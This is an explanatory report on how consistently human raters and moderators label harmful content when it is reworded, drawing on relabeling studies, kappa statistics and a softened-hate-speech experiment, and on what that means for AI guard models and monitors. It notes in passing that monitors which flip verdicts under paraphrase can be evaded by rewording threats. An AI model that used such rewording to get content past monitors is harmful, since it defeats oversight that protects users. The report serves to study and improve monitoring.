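# How consistently human content moderators judge reworded content, and what that means for AI monitors

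## What consistency under rewording means and how it is measured

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and messages a platform leaves up and which it removes, hides or restricts. Suppose one reader of a news story tells another, "You are too stupid to vote," and a third reader tells the same person, "You are so stupid that you shouldn't vote." Both comments make the same insult with about the same force, so a moderator or a piece of software that removes one and keeps the other has judged one of them wrongly. If the third reader had instead written, "I don't think you know enough about this to vote on it," it would be much less clear that this comment and the original insult deserved the same treatment, and a moderator who removed only the insult might be right.

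Consistency under rewording is the extent to which a decision about a text stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning relevant to the decision does not. It has become a practical concern because platforms and AI companies now leave much of this judging to software. An AI monitor is any AI system that reads text and decides whether it is harmful. Some monitors are guard models, which developers build to score another AI system's prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Others are LLM labelers, general-purpose large language models asked to label content, for instance as toxic or not toxic. If a monitor's verdict depends on phrasing, people can keep rewording a threat until it gets past the monitor, while harmless writers are penalized for how they talk.

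### Who labels, and how a label becomes gold

Researchers hire crowd workers through sites such as Prolific to do much of their labeling. These workers are raters, whose labels go into a dataset and don't affect whether the comment stays up. Moderators decide whether to keep or remove content. Volunteer moderators enforce their own community's rules on forums such as those on Reddit. Paid moderators work for a platform or one of its vendors and apply a detailed internal policy.

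*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy in paid moderation. Policy experts write and interpret the rules, highly trained specialists produce the most trusted labels, leads supervise, and a large workforce of agents labels content at scale. Labels from lower levels cost less and are less trustworthy. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, explains how platforms audit moderation decisions. They can have someone review a sample of finished decisions again, or they can add items with known answers to the ordinary queue. These planted items have to look exactly like real ones, which is hard when a reviewer would normally check the user's history.

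The raters' labels must then be combined into a gold label, which everyone afterwards treats as correct. A simple method is to take the majority vote. If three raters each mislabel one comment in ten, independently of one another, their majority is wrong on fewer than three comments in a hundred. This calculation only holds if the errors are independent. Structured errors follow some feature of the text or its position, so they do not average out. If all three raters overlook an insult because it contains no swear word, the majority label will be wrong too.

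Other methods involve more work on disputed items. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a paper on a guard for text and images, two people labeled items as allow, warn, review or refuse. Items went to adjudication if the two disagreed, or if they agreed but a separate model's assessment differed. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators applied a written safety policy from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and their labels became the gold standard for testing a guard system. Pinterest's specialists label and adjudicate a "Golden Set", which the company uses to score both human agents and language models.

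Some gold labels now start with models instead of people. *ProGuard* (2025), another guard for text and images, and *PlanGuard* (2026), a guard that screens robots' plans, both took their training labels from votes among three models. People checked the labels afterwards. For *PlanGuard*, three experts relabeled a random 1% of the training set without seeing the models' votes, and experts reviewed the whole test set. Human judgment still determines whether the models voted correctly.

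A guard model typically turns a text into a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that an answer is safe. During training, developers show it many labeled texts and adjust it until its numbers fit the labels. A decision threshold, often 0.5, then converts the number into a verdict. To measure the monitor's accuracy, researchers run it on texts with gold labels and count the matches. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), for example, measures accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human-annotated safety labels. Human judgment can therefore shape both the labels used to train the monitor and the labels used to test it. A monitor that was more consistent than its raters would lose accuracy where the raters had been inconsistent.

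### Four sources of a changed decision

If a platform took down "You are too stupid to vote" in March and left up "You are so stupid that you shouldn't vote" in April, the change in wording would be only one possible reason for the different decisions.

The same moderator may have decided both cases and judged differently on another day. Intra-rater agreement is how often one person gives the same item the same label on two occasions. Its complement, repeat disagreement, is the share of unchanged items that a person or model labels differently the second time. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) found that raters label about a quarter of hard items differently when they see them again.

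The labels may also differ because two different moderators handled the comments. Inter-rater agreement is how often different people give the same item the same label, and it can be low even when they are careful. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that what people call toxic varies with their identity and their experience of harassment. Two raters who differ in these ways may disagree with each other even if each is consistent.

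The question or the context may also have changed. A rater can answer yes to "Is this comment toxic?" and no to "Should this comment come down?" without contradiction. A rater who sees the whole thread might find that the insult is a joke between friends, or the last in a series of forty.

The wording itself becomes the likely cause only once researchers have accounted for those three explanations. In practice they cannot remove repeat disagreement, so they have to measure it and subtract it. If raters change their label on 12 of 100 comments when they see the identical text again, and on 20 of 100 when they see a reworded version after the same interval, the rewording effect is 8 percentage points. Reporting the 20 alone would overstate the effect by including label changes that raters make even when the text is identical.

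A rater who sees both versions of an item in one sitting may remember the first answer and repeat it. Giving the two versions to different raters avoids this but introduces differences between people, which random assignment can even out if there are enough raters. Software also needs a baseline, because its scores can change even when the content does not. Tian and colleagues describe how Pinterest periodically reruns the same language model with the same prompt on a fixed set of items. A significant change in the scores then points to a fault in the pipeline or to randomness in how the model runs.

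### Three kinds of rewording

Rewordings differ in what they leave alone. The insult from the opening can serve for all three kinds.

| What changes | Reworded version of "You are too stupid to vote" |
|---|---|
| Form only | "You are so stupid that you shouldn't vote." |
| Tone | "I don't think you know enough about this to vote on it." |
| Who is addressed | "They are too stupid to vote." |

When only the form of a post changes, its claim, rudeness and target stay the same, and it is hard to think of a moderation rule under which the verdict should change. Any change beyond repeat disagreement (how often verdicts differ when the same text is judged again) counts against whoever made the decision.

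Changes of tone are harder to judge because many definitions of harm include tone. Many researchers have measured toxicity with Perspective API, a scoring tool from Google's Jigsaw team. (Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the tool's last day.) The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the tool defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably drive people out of a discussion. Under that definition, the polite version is less toxic than the insult, so a monitor that gave both the same score would be consistent but wrong. Softening the tone also usually changes the content at least slightly. In the example, "stupid" has become "don't know enough about this", which is a narrower charge and one that the other person could answer.

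Who a comment addresses also matters. "You are too stupid to vote" insults someone in the conversation, who may well leave because of it. "They are too stupid to vote" is about people who may never see it, which can make the comment milder. But if "they" refers to a religious or ethnic group, the comment may fall under a hate speech rule that would not apply to a quarrel between two individuals.

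So whether a rewording preserves the relevant meaning depends on the rule in force. A rule against false information about elections would apply equally to a wrong polling date whether the language was polite or insulting, and whether the writer said "you" or "they". When a rewording changes the tone or addressee, a different verdict is therefore not necessarily an error. Someone has to decide which way the verdict should have moved and how far, and that decision usually relies on human labels.

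### Raw agreement, kappa and label flips

Raw agreement is the share of items that get the same label in two labelings. The calculation is the same whether the labelings come from two raters, one rater on two days, a person and a monitor, or one monitor labeling the original texts and then the reworded ones.

Raw agreement looks flattering when one label is rare, and on most platforms the harmful label is rare. The statistician Jacob Cohen pointed out, as McHugh recounts, that people who are merely guessing will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

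κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each label appears in each labeling. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance, and negative when it is below chance.

Take 100 comments and two labelings. Each flags 10 comments as harmful, and they have 5 of those in common.

| | Second labeling: harmful | Second labeling: harmless | Total |
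|---|---|---|---|
| First labeling: harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First labeling: harmless | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The labelings agree on 5 + 85 = 90 comments, so raw agreement is 90%. Two labelings that each flagged a tenth of the comments at random would agree on "harmful" for 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of them and on "harmless" for 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, which puts agreement a little under halfway between chance and perfect. Kappa is arguably closer than raw agreement to what a moderator would care about, since only 5 of the 15 comments flagged in at least one labeling were flagged in both.

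Kappa depends on how common each label is, as well as on how often the labelings agree. *The Kappa Statistic* (Di Eugenio and Glass, 2004) illustrates this with two pairs of labelings that each agree on 90 of 100 items. Kappa is 0.80 when both labels are equally common, but just below zero when each labeling uses the rare label only five times and never on the same item. Di Eugenio and Glass recommend also reporting 2pₒ − 1, which ignores how rare the labels are. For the 100 comments above, that figure is 0.80, while kappa is 0.44. A kappa from a research dataset that is half harmful is therefore not really comparable with one from a live queue that is mostly harmless. Fixed cut-offs deserve some suspicion for the same reason. One common convention is to discount any kappa below 0.67, but Klaus Krippendorff, whose work it comes from, regarded that only as a plausible standard.

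The most direct measure of consistency under rewording is the label flip, a change of verdict between two versions of one item. Pinneri and Louizos found that guard models flip under paraphrase, but the number of flips depends on the decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a safety score that moves from 0.52 to 0.48 produces a flip, while one that falls from 0.95 to 0.55 does not, although the fall is ten times as large. The count also depends on the number of paraphrases, because Pinneri and Louizos count an original as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets the other verdict. If every paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping, an original with ten paraphrases would have about a 40% chance of counting as flipped. That 40% is not comparable to a human repeat-disagreement rate based on one repeat judgment per item.

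None of these measures shows whether a decision is right. A monitor that labeled all 100 comments harmless would never change its decision when a comment was reworded. It would also match the first labeling on 90 comments, with a kappa of zero. Tian and colleagues therefore distinguish reliability (consistency among labelers) from correctness (agreement with the Golden Set). When reliability is high and correctness is low, the labelers are all making the same mistake.

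### People as the yardstick

Measuring correctness requires a reference, which is nearly always human judgment. Abercrombie and colleagues note that inter-rater agreement is often used as the upper bound on a model's performance on a task. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation but does not specify the ground truth, according to *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*.

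Companies are making large decisions based on such comparisons. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI enforcement across its apps once the systems consistently did better than its current methods, and that it would rely less on outside vendors. Hutchinson (2026), citing Axios, reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June. In November Meta said that the newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees who spoke to the *Guardian* described wrongful removals and a poor grasp of nuance.

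A figure like "13 percent fewer mistakes" depends on an answer key written by people. If those people would have labeled a fair number of the items differently two weeks later, or if the items had been worded slightly differently, then some of the mistakes counted on both sides are really errors in the key. Are human decisions stable enough to set the target for a monitor?

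## The same raters asked again two weeks later

The simplest way to measure how stable people's labels are is to show them the same items again after a delay. Researchers on language technology rarely report doing this. When Abercrombie and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, in September 2022, they found only 56 papers out of more than 80,000 that reported intra-rater agreement, though many of the rest had no reason to report it. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation, and only one was about abusive language. Where the papers made the interval clear, raters had mostly relabeled items within a single session, when they were likely to remember their first answers.

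### A quarter of the labels changed

Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own relabeling experiment, described in a paper first posted in 2023 and revised in 2025. They took 50 items from each of four published datasets, choosing items on which the original raters had disagreed. Across the four tasks, raters judged whether a text was offensive, what sentiment it expressed, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether an expression referred to anything. Thirty crowd workers began the study, all of them in the United States, with English as a first language and a perfect approval record on Prolific. The researchers invited them back two weeks later. The results come from the 16 people who finished both rounds of all four tasks.

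| Task | Same rater, two weeks apart | Two different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Whether an expression refers to anything | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Raters therefore changed 25.6% of their labels on offensive language, although the text was the same. Across the four tasks, the most consistent rater repeated 81.5% of labels and the least consistent repeated 67.5%. Because everyone was inconsistent to a similar degree, a few careless people could not have produced this result. Raters were no more consistent on the two social tasks (offense and sentiment) than on the two linguistic ones, though Abercrombie and colleagues had expected them to be, since people might hold settled opinions on social questions.

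The offensive-language labels look worse when measured by Cohen's kappa, which averaged 0.27 for the same rater asked twice and 0.05 for two different raters. On items selected for disagreement, different raters agreed barely more often than chance would predict.

In a companion study, *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked whether a change of language would make hate speech labels less stable. They had 30 native German speakers who were fluent in English label 96 comments, half in each language. Expert translators had prepared the two versions of each comment, taking care to keep the level of abuse the same. At least two weeks later the raters labeled the comments again, half in the same language as before and half in the other one. Twenty-eight people finished, and the analysis covers the 22 who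 also passed every attention check.

These raters gave the same label in both rounds 74.5% of the time, almost exactly the figure for offensive language in the other study. They waited two to eight weeks between rounds, and those who waited longest were no less consistent than the rest.

Raters changed fewer labels when a comment was translated (23.1%) than when it stayed in the same language (27.7%). Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran had expected the opposite, because earlier research had found that people feel swearwords less strongly in a second language and sometimes reach different moral verdicts in it. Translation changes a comment's form about as thoroughly as possible, so the study is also a small test of rewording, with a rewording effect of minus 4.6 percentage points. This is not enough evidence to conclude that translation makes people's judgments more consistent. Abercrombie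 and colleagues suspect that 96 comments are too few to separate an effect of language from other causes of changed labels, and 8 of the 22 raters were more consistent when the language stayed the same.

Raters' agreement with their own earlier labels varied far more here than in the four-task study, from 91.6% down to 20.0%. Someone who answered at random would match their earlier labels about half the time, so the person who reversed four labels in five must have been doing something systematic, such as mixing up the two answer buttons, whose order the researchers had shuffled. Yet this person passed all the attention checks. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 77%, still far below the perfect stability that most users of such labels assume.

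### What a one-in-four rate implies about a rater

Repeat disagreement of 25% may sound as though raters hardly know what they think. A simple model suggests something milder. Suppose that a rater flags a given item with probability *p* each time they see it, regardless of what they answered before. They contradict themselves if they flag it the first time and not the second, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or if they do the reverse, which has the same probability. The repeat disagreement is therefore

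2*p*(1 − *p*)

Setting this equal to 0.256 gives a *p* of about 0.85 or 0.15. A rater who would call "You are too stupid to vote" offensive on 85 days out of 100 has a fairly clear view of it, but if asked twice would still give different answers about a quarter of the time, since either label could be the unusual one.

The value of 0.85 works like an average, and few items need be anywhere near it. The same 25.6% would result if raters chose at random on half of the items and always gave the same label on the rest. The hate speech study contains some evidence for a mixture like this. If 22 people each gave the same usual label 85% of the time, their majority label would almost never change. But it changed on 11.6% of the comments between rounds, so the group must have been close to evenly split on some of them. Raters also tended to change their own labels on the comments where they disagreed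 with each other, with a correlation of 0.62 across comments between agreement with others and agreement with oneself.

The model can also be used to ask how much of the disagreement *between* people comes from inconsistency *within* them. If raters differ in how likely they are to flag an item, then, on average,

disagreement between raters = disagreement within raters + 2 × variance of *p* across raters

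On the offensive-language items, two different raters disagreed 31.7% of the time, and the same rater disagreed with their own earlier rating 25.6% of the time. Within-person inconsistency could therefore account for about four fifths of the disagreement between people (25.6 / 31.7), and stable differences between people are needed to explain only the remaining 6.1 points. The same calculation gives about seven tenths for the hate speech comments, where two raters disagreed 35.8% of the time.

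This arithmetic assumes that raters label independently of one another and that each rater's second label is independent of the first once *p* is fixed. If some people remembered their first answers and repeated them, their real inconsistency is greater than the figures show. The arithmetic also assumes that each person's *p* stays the same over the two weeks. Anyone who reconsidered and changed their mind for good would count as inconsistent, although they may have learned something. The two percentages come from 16 people and 50 items, so the "four fifths" could easily be far off.

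When two raters call a difficult comment offensive and a third does not, there is a fair chance that the third would agree with them if asked again two weeks later. The split vote therefore may not reflect a lasting difference of opinion.

### Telling subjective items from ambiguous ones

Abercrombie and colleagues proposed a reliability-stability matrix, which they hoped would help diagnose why raters disagree. Reliability is agreement between raters, and stability is a rater's agreement with their own earlier label. The percentages below show where the 50 offensive-language items fell in the matrix.

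| | Raters disagree with one another | Raters agree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals are consistent | Subjective: 18% | Straightforward: 38% |
| Individuals are inconsistent | Ambiguous or difficult: 30% | Systematic errors or changing values: 14% |

Asking the same raters again can help show whether they disagree because their values differ or because the content is ambiguous. Raters with firm but opposing views about an insult will each repeat their own label, but a rater who finds the insult hard to interpret may label it differently the second time. The distinction matters to a platform because it could clear up some ambiguity by rewriting its guidelines or showing moderators more context, but if moderators' values differ, it would have to choose whose view to enforce.

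To test the matrix, two postdoctoral researchers labeled each item subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. If the matrix worked, the items labeled subjective should have shown higher intra-rater agreement than those labeled ambiguous. But the two researchers agreed little on the labels, with a kappa of 0.26 for offensive language and 0.02 for the task about referring expressions. After they settled their differences in discussion with a third researcher, the final labels still had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement (p = 0.26).

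The distinction may still be real despite this failure, because the experts' labels may have been too poor to test it against. Items' positions in the matrix were also imprecise, because each item's intra-rater agreement came from only 16 pairs of labels. When the true rate is 75%, an estimate from 16 pairs has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, enough to put many items in the wrong box. This probably explains some of the 14% of items in the "errors" box, since under the model above, raters cannot on average agree with one another more than they agree with themselves.

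For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, annotators reviewed their labels with one another's choices in view. They corrected the mistakes they noticed and recorded what kind of disagreement remained. This may well be a better way to find plain errors, but it can't measure how often annotators disagree with their own earlier labels, because once they see their colleagues' answers, they are no longer making the same judgment.

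### Hard items, few raters and inattention

The one-in-four figure may be too high for content in general, because Abercrombie and colleagues picked the items in their four-task study for having drawn disagreement, and easy items would surely have produced steadier labels. The hate speech study partly answers this objection. It used 96 of the 99 comments in an existing test set, without selecting for disagreement, and the raters still changed about a quarter of their labels.

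The French study *ToxiFrench* (Delaval, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had its main annotator relabel 500 forum comments, half of which the annotator had originally called toxic. The new labels matched the old ones 97–98% of the time, while a second annotator matched the first on 90%. The main annotator's two sets of labels therefore differed only about a quarter as often as the two annotators' labels did, the opposite of the pattern in the offensive-language data. One person's record is thin evidence about people in general, but this person had labeled thousands of comments under a single definition. Abercrombie and colleagues mention another high figure, a kappa of 0.89 for experts who labeled abusive language under closer supervision. Practice and supervision may therefore reduce repeat disagreement considerably, although neither comparison separates their effects from the difficulty of the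 material.

Borderline judgments seem especially unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. When their first preference had been slight, that fell to 59%. They were judging which answer was better, not whether it was harmful, but moderators face the same difficulty with a comment that is close to breaking the rules.

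Inattention is harder to rule out. Crowd workers are paid by the task, and Abercrombie and colleagues accept that some of their raters may not have been reading closely. But attentive people also change their minds. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people whether someone should sacrifice one life to save five in each of six scenarios, then asked again 6–8 days later. They kept only the 288 people who passed an attention check both times. On a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not", 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint and another 11% moved onto or off it. If the scale is read as three verdicts (should, neither, should not), a quarter of the verdicts changed.

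*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request to an AI system is from 0 to 100. It identifies three pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. When the same person rated both versions, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded request for essentially the same plan. Some of these differences would presumably have occurred without any rewording, but no one in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice, so the data can't show how many. Three pairs is also a very small sample. Ghafouri and colleagues do report that the inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

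Their other result is more worrying for anyone who relies on majority votes. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. If inconsistent raters lean toward leniency, their errors are systematic. However, the scale itself could explain part of this pattern. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent because their scores have little room to differ.

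### Taking inconsistency out of a classifier's score

If human labels waver this much, a classifier's score against them is hard to interpret. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) devised a correction in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. They define a rater's *primary label* as the one that person would give most often if they labeled the same item many times with no memory of having done so. They argue that a classifier should be scored against each person's primary label, so that it doesn't lose credit when someone happens to give an unusual answer.

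Gordon and colleagues base their correction on repeat labels. They use the same formula as the model above, but *p* is now the probability that a label differs from the rater's primary label. They had 100,696 repeat labels from a dataset of comments that Google's Jigsaw team released for training toxicity classifiers. They sorted the comments into 20 bands by how divided the raters were and estimated *p* separately for each band. In one closely divided band, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies that 17.6% of the labels differed from the rater's primary label.

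The next step is to adjust the vote on each comment. For a yes-or-no question, if *v* is the share of raters who called the comment toxic and *f* is the probability that a label isn't primary, the corrected share is

(*v* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*)

Suppose 70% of raters call a comment toxic and *f* is 0.10. The corrected share is 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%. This matches the observed 70%, because 90% of the 75% who really consider the comment toxic would say so, as would 10% of the other 25%. The correction moves shares away from 50%. Gordon and colleagues then draw about ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and score the classifier against each label separately, so that minority views count too.

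They report the result as ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The best published classifier on the Jigsaw task had reached 0.95 against majority labels. Under the new scoring, even a hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority label, which would have scored 1 before, reached only 0.73. A real model that Gordon and colleagues tested fell from 0.97 to 0.73.

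This drop occurs because raters disagree with each other, and a single verdict cannot match them all. Raters' inconsistency with themselves does not explain it. The imaginary classifier scores 0.697 against individual raters' original labels, and removing the inconsistency raises the score to 0.734. Only about half of the corrected toxic labels fell on comments that the majority considered toxic, so a classifier that follows the majority will miss the other half.

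This seems to conflict with the estimate that inconsistency accounts for four fifths of the disagreement between people. Some of the conflict comes from how the question is framed. Applied to the average figures for offensive language, Gordon and colleagues' formula implies that if everyone always gave their primary label, two raters would disagree about 12.5% of the time instead of 31.7%. That cuts disagreement by three fifths and leaves about twice the 6.1 points in the earlier calculation. The two calculations differ because removing inconsistency also reveals some differences of opinion that it had hidden.

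The correction may also be incomplete. Gordon and colleagues checked it on 2,662 cases in which someone had labeled the same comment at least three times, and they treated that person's most frequent answer as the true primary label. The correction closed only about a third of the gap between the ROC AUC from ordinary labels and the ROC AUC from these primary labels. A second way of estimating inconsistency, which predicts each rater's label from the labels of similar raters, put the best achievable score at 0.81 instead of 0.73. The exact limit is therefore uncertain, but both estimates are far below the 0.95 that made toxicity detection look nearly solved.

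Gordon and colleagues raise another problem with treating the primary label as the right answer. A person who wavers over a comment might be content with either label, but the method still counts the less frequent one as a mistake.

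## People moderating hate speech in softened words

The translators who prepared the German and English comments for Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran tried to keep the level of abuse the same. Someone trying to get an insult past a moderator is more likely to keep the point and soften the words. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how people moderate comments softened this way, but their aim was to spare moderators some of the distress of reading hate speech all day. Other researchers had blurred or grayed out disturbing images for the same purpose without making moderators less accurate, and Park and colleagues tried the equivalent with text.

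### Softening the offensive phrases

The researchers took 100 comments from K-HATERS, a dataset of Korean news comments in which people had labelled hate speech and the offensive phrases in it. Half of the comments were hateful and half were harmless, and all of them made sense without the news article. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote ten euphemistic versions of each hateful comment, changing only the offensive phrases. An automatic check discarded versions whose meaning had changed too much, and the two lead authors then picked the three versions of each comment that best preserved its meaning. For example, in a comment blaming women for Korea's "downfall", that word became "embarrassing moment". Phrases in the harmless comments were also reworded, but not into euphemisms.

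Eighty people, with an average age of 24, played moderators for a fictional news site. Eleven of them had moderated a real online community. Participants rated the severity of each comment from 1 to 5 and decided whether to keep or delete it. Park and colleagues divided them into four groups of 20, which saw different versions of the comments. In two of the groups, a gray box covered the target, the people the comment attacked.

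| What the group saw | Severity of hateful comments | Accuracy | Recall | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 3.94 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 18 |
| Softened wording | 3.66 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 26 |
| Original wording, target hidden | 3.56 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 18 |
| Softened wording, target hidden, both revealed on request | 3.58 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 25 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that matched the dataset's labels, and recall is the share of hateful comments that participants deleted.

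Participants rated the hateful comments as milder when the wording was softened, and the difference was significant after Park and colleagues adjusted for how each person used the scale. But they deleted about as many of them, on average 31 of the 50 in the original wording and 33 or 34 in the softened wording, a difference that was not significant. The accuracy figures imply that they also deleted about 2 of the 50 harmless comments in the original wording and 3 or 4 in the reworded versions. If anything, people who saw softened phrases were slightly more willing to delete comments.

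Participants also took significantly longer to judge the softened comments, at about 16 seconds each instead of 11. This extra time may be why the softened wording did not leave them any less tired or upset.

### From spotting words to judging the whole comment

Park and colleagues interviewed half of the participants afterwards. Many of those who could see the original phrases said they had looked for explicit insults. One thought that wording alone could decide whether a comment should stay or go, even if the content was the same. Participants who saw softened phrases more often described weighing the comment as a whole. For instance, they might keep a criticism that gave reasons and delete one that spread false news or attacked people from a particular region. One of them pointed out that a sentence can still demean a group after someone has toned down its wording.

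This would explain why severity ratings fell while deletions did not. A participant could find a comment less severe and still think it broke a rule against demeaning people because of their sex or nationality.

*Differential perceptions of and reactions to incivil and intolerant user comments* (2023), a survey experiment with 964 German internet users, also found that intolerant statements made people more inclined to delete a comment, while profanity and attacks on arguments did not. However, Kalch and Naab found in *Antworten, Bewerten, Melden* that users did act against impolite comments attacking Muslims, by flagging them or replying.

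The HateBuffer interviews also suggest a less reassuring explanation for the steady deletion rate. Participants knew that the system had softened the phrases, and several tried to work out the original wording. One said that a phrase like "a person with foggy mind" made the insult easy to guess. Another often decided to delete by imagining the worst case. These participants were judging the comment they thought someone had written, which was harsher than the one on the screen. In ordinary moderation, a poster who replaces a slur with a euphemism doesn't announce it, so a moderator has less reason to look for the slur.

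Marks on the screen also helped participants. In every group, the system underlined the offensive phrase and shaded or covered the target. Park and colleagues also marked key words in the harmless comments, so a mark did not reveal that a comment was hateful. But the marks did show participants which words to think about, whereas a moderator skimming an unmarked comment could easily miss a euphemism.

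During the interviews, some participants from the softened-wording and hidden-target groups said they would now delete comments they had kept. Many of these comments had contained slurs for feminists, Chinese people or Japanese people, which the system had covered or replaced with neutral terms. Park and colleagues do not report how many decisions people wanted to change, and participants would probably have reconsidered some even if the text had stayed the same, as people did in the relabeling studies. But the missing slurs probably contributed. The participants who could click to see the original words had the highest recall, and Park and colleagues suggest that seeing such slurs may be the reason.

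### What similar averages can hide

Park and colleagues argue that a moderator's decision about a comment softened by HateBuffer could reasonably stand for the original, because HateBuffer preserves the comment's hateful intent and changes only its style. They add that this needs more investigation, partly because a user who appeals a removal would be defending words that the moderator may never have seen.

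The experiment was too small to support a firm conclusion about recall. The standard deviation across participants was 0.28 for the original wording and 0.24 for the softened wording, with 20 people in each group. The standard error of the difference is therefore

√(0.28²/20 + 0.24²/20) ≈ 0.082

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors, or 16 percentage points, on either side of the observed 5-point rise, so softening could plausibly have lowered recall by as much as 11 points or raised it by as much as 21. A platform would care about an 11-point fall, which would leave up five or six more of every 50 hateful comments.

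The interval is this wide because participants differed so much. Among those who saw the original wording, one deleted 5% of the hateful comments and another deleted 98%. With that much variation, Park and colleagues would have needed more than 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference. The accuracy estimate is more precise (a 1-point rise, give or take about 7 points), but accuracy can stay level while people become harsher on both hateful and harmless comments.

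Even a much larger experiment with this design would not show how often softening changes a verdict, because nobody judges both versions of a comment. The deletion rate would rise from 62% to 67% if softening turned 5% of verdicts from keep to delete and changed no others. It would rise by the same amount if softening turned 38% from keep to delete and 33% from delete to keep, which would change 71% of verdicts. The true share is surely much closer to 5%, but it can't be calculated from the averages. For the same reason, these results are not comparable with the label flips that Pinneri and Louizos count when they paraphrase text for guard models.

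Park and colleagues also scored every decision against the label for the original comment. "Embarrassing moment" is a weaker charge than "downfall", and some softened comments may have become mild enough to leave up. If a participant noticed this and kept the comment, Park and colleagues would have counted the decision as a mistake.

A more informative experiment would show each participant half of the comments in the original wording and half in softened wording, and swap the halves for other participants. Each person's leniency would then affect both versions, so differences between people would largely cancel out. Repeating some comments unchanged after a delay would measure how often people change their own judgments of the same wording.

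### Who reacts to swearing and dialect

An average can also hide differences in how much wording matters to different people. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked raters in the United States how offensive and how racist they found posts. In the first of two studies, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Five were vulgar but otherwise harmless, such as a complaint about mosquito bites. Five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and five expressed prejudice against Black people in clean language.

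People with more traditional values found the vulgar posts more offensive, with a correlation of 0.25. The correlation was 0.17 for conservative politics and 0.11 for the belief that there is one correct way to use English. These effects are modest, and even traditional values account for only about 6% (0.25 squared) of the variation in people's ratings of the vulgar posts. Raters' scores on a scale of racist beliefs account for much more of the variation, about 26%, in how offensive they found the prejudiced posts about Black people.

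White raters did not find the posts in African American English significantly more offensive than Black raters did, though Sap and colleagues had expected them to. Raters' political views mattered more than their race. In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people judging each one. Conservative raters found posts in African American English both more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. The gap in racism ratings was wider for posts containing a form of the N-word that some Black speakers have reclaimed.

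Raters' race does seem to affect how offensive they find comments more generally. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reports that Black participants rated the same comments as significantly more offensive than every other racial group did, while men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

Sap and colleagues showed raters vulgar posts, posts in dialect and prejudiced posts that were about different things, rather than reworded versions of the same post. A rater who disliked a post in African American English may therefore have been reacting to what it said. To isolate the effect of dialect, researchers would have to show people the same post in two dialects. The results still make it likely that the size of a rewording effect depends on who is rating. Adding a swearword to a harmless comment would probably change more labels in a group of traditionalists than in a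 mixed group. A majority vote would not remove a systematic error like this.

AI monitors may learn such reactions from their training labels. Sap and colleagues compared Perspective API's toxicity scores with people's ratings of how racist posts in African American English were. The scores correlated more strongly with the ratings of people who believed in "correct" English than with those of people who did not, a difference of 0.14. Sap and colleagues call this comparison a pilot study, and it does not trace the pattern to particular training labels.

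### The missing experiment on matched paraphrases

There appears to be no published experiment in which people decide whether to keep or delete matched paraphrases of the same harmful comments. Experiments on what users want platforms to remove usually vary the substance as well as the wording. For instance, Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024) distinguish incivility, intolerance and violent threats in *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses matched paraphrases, but to study a narrower change, from "you" to "they".

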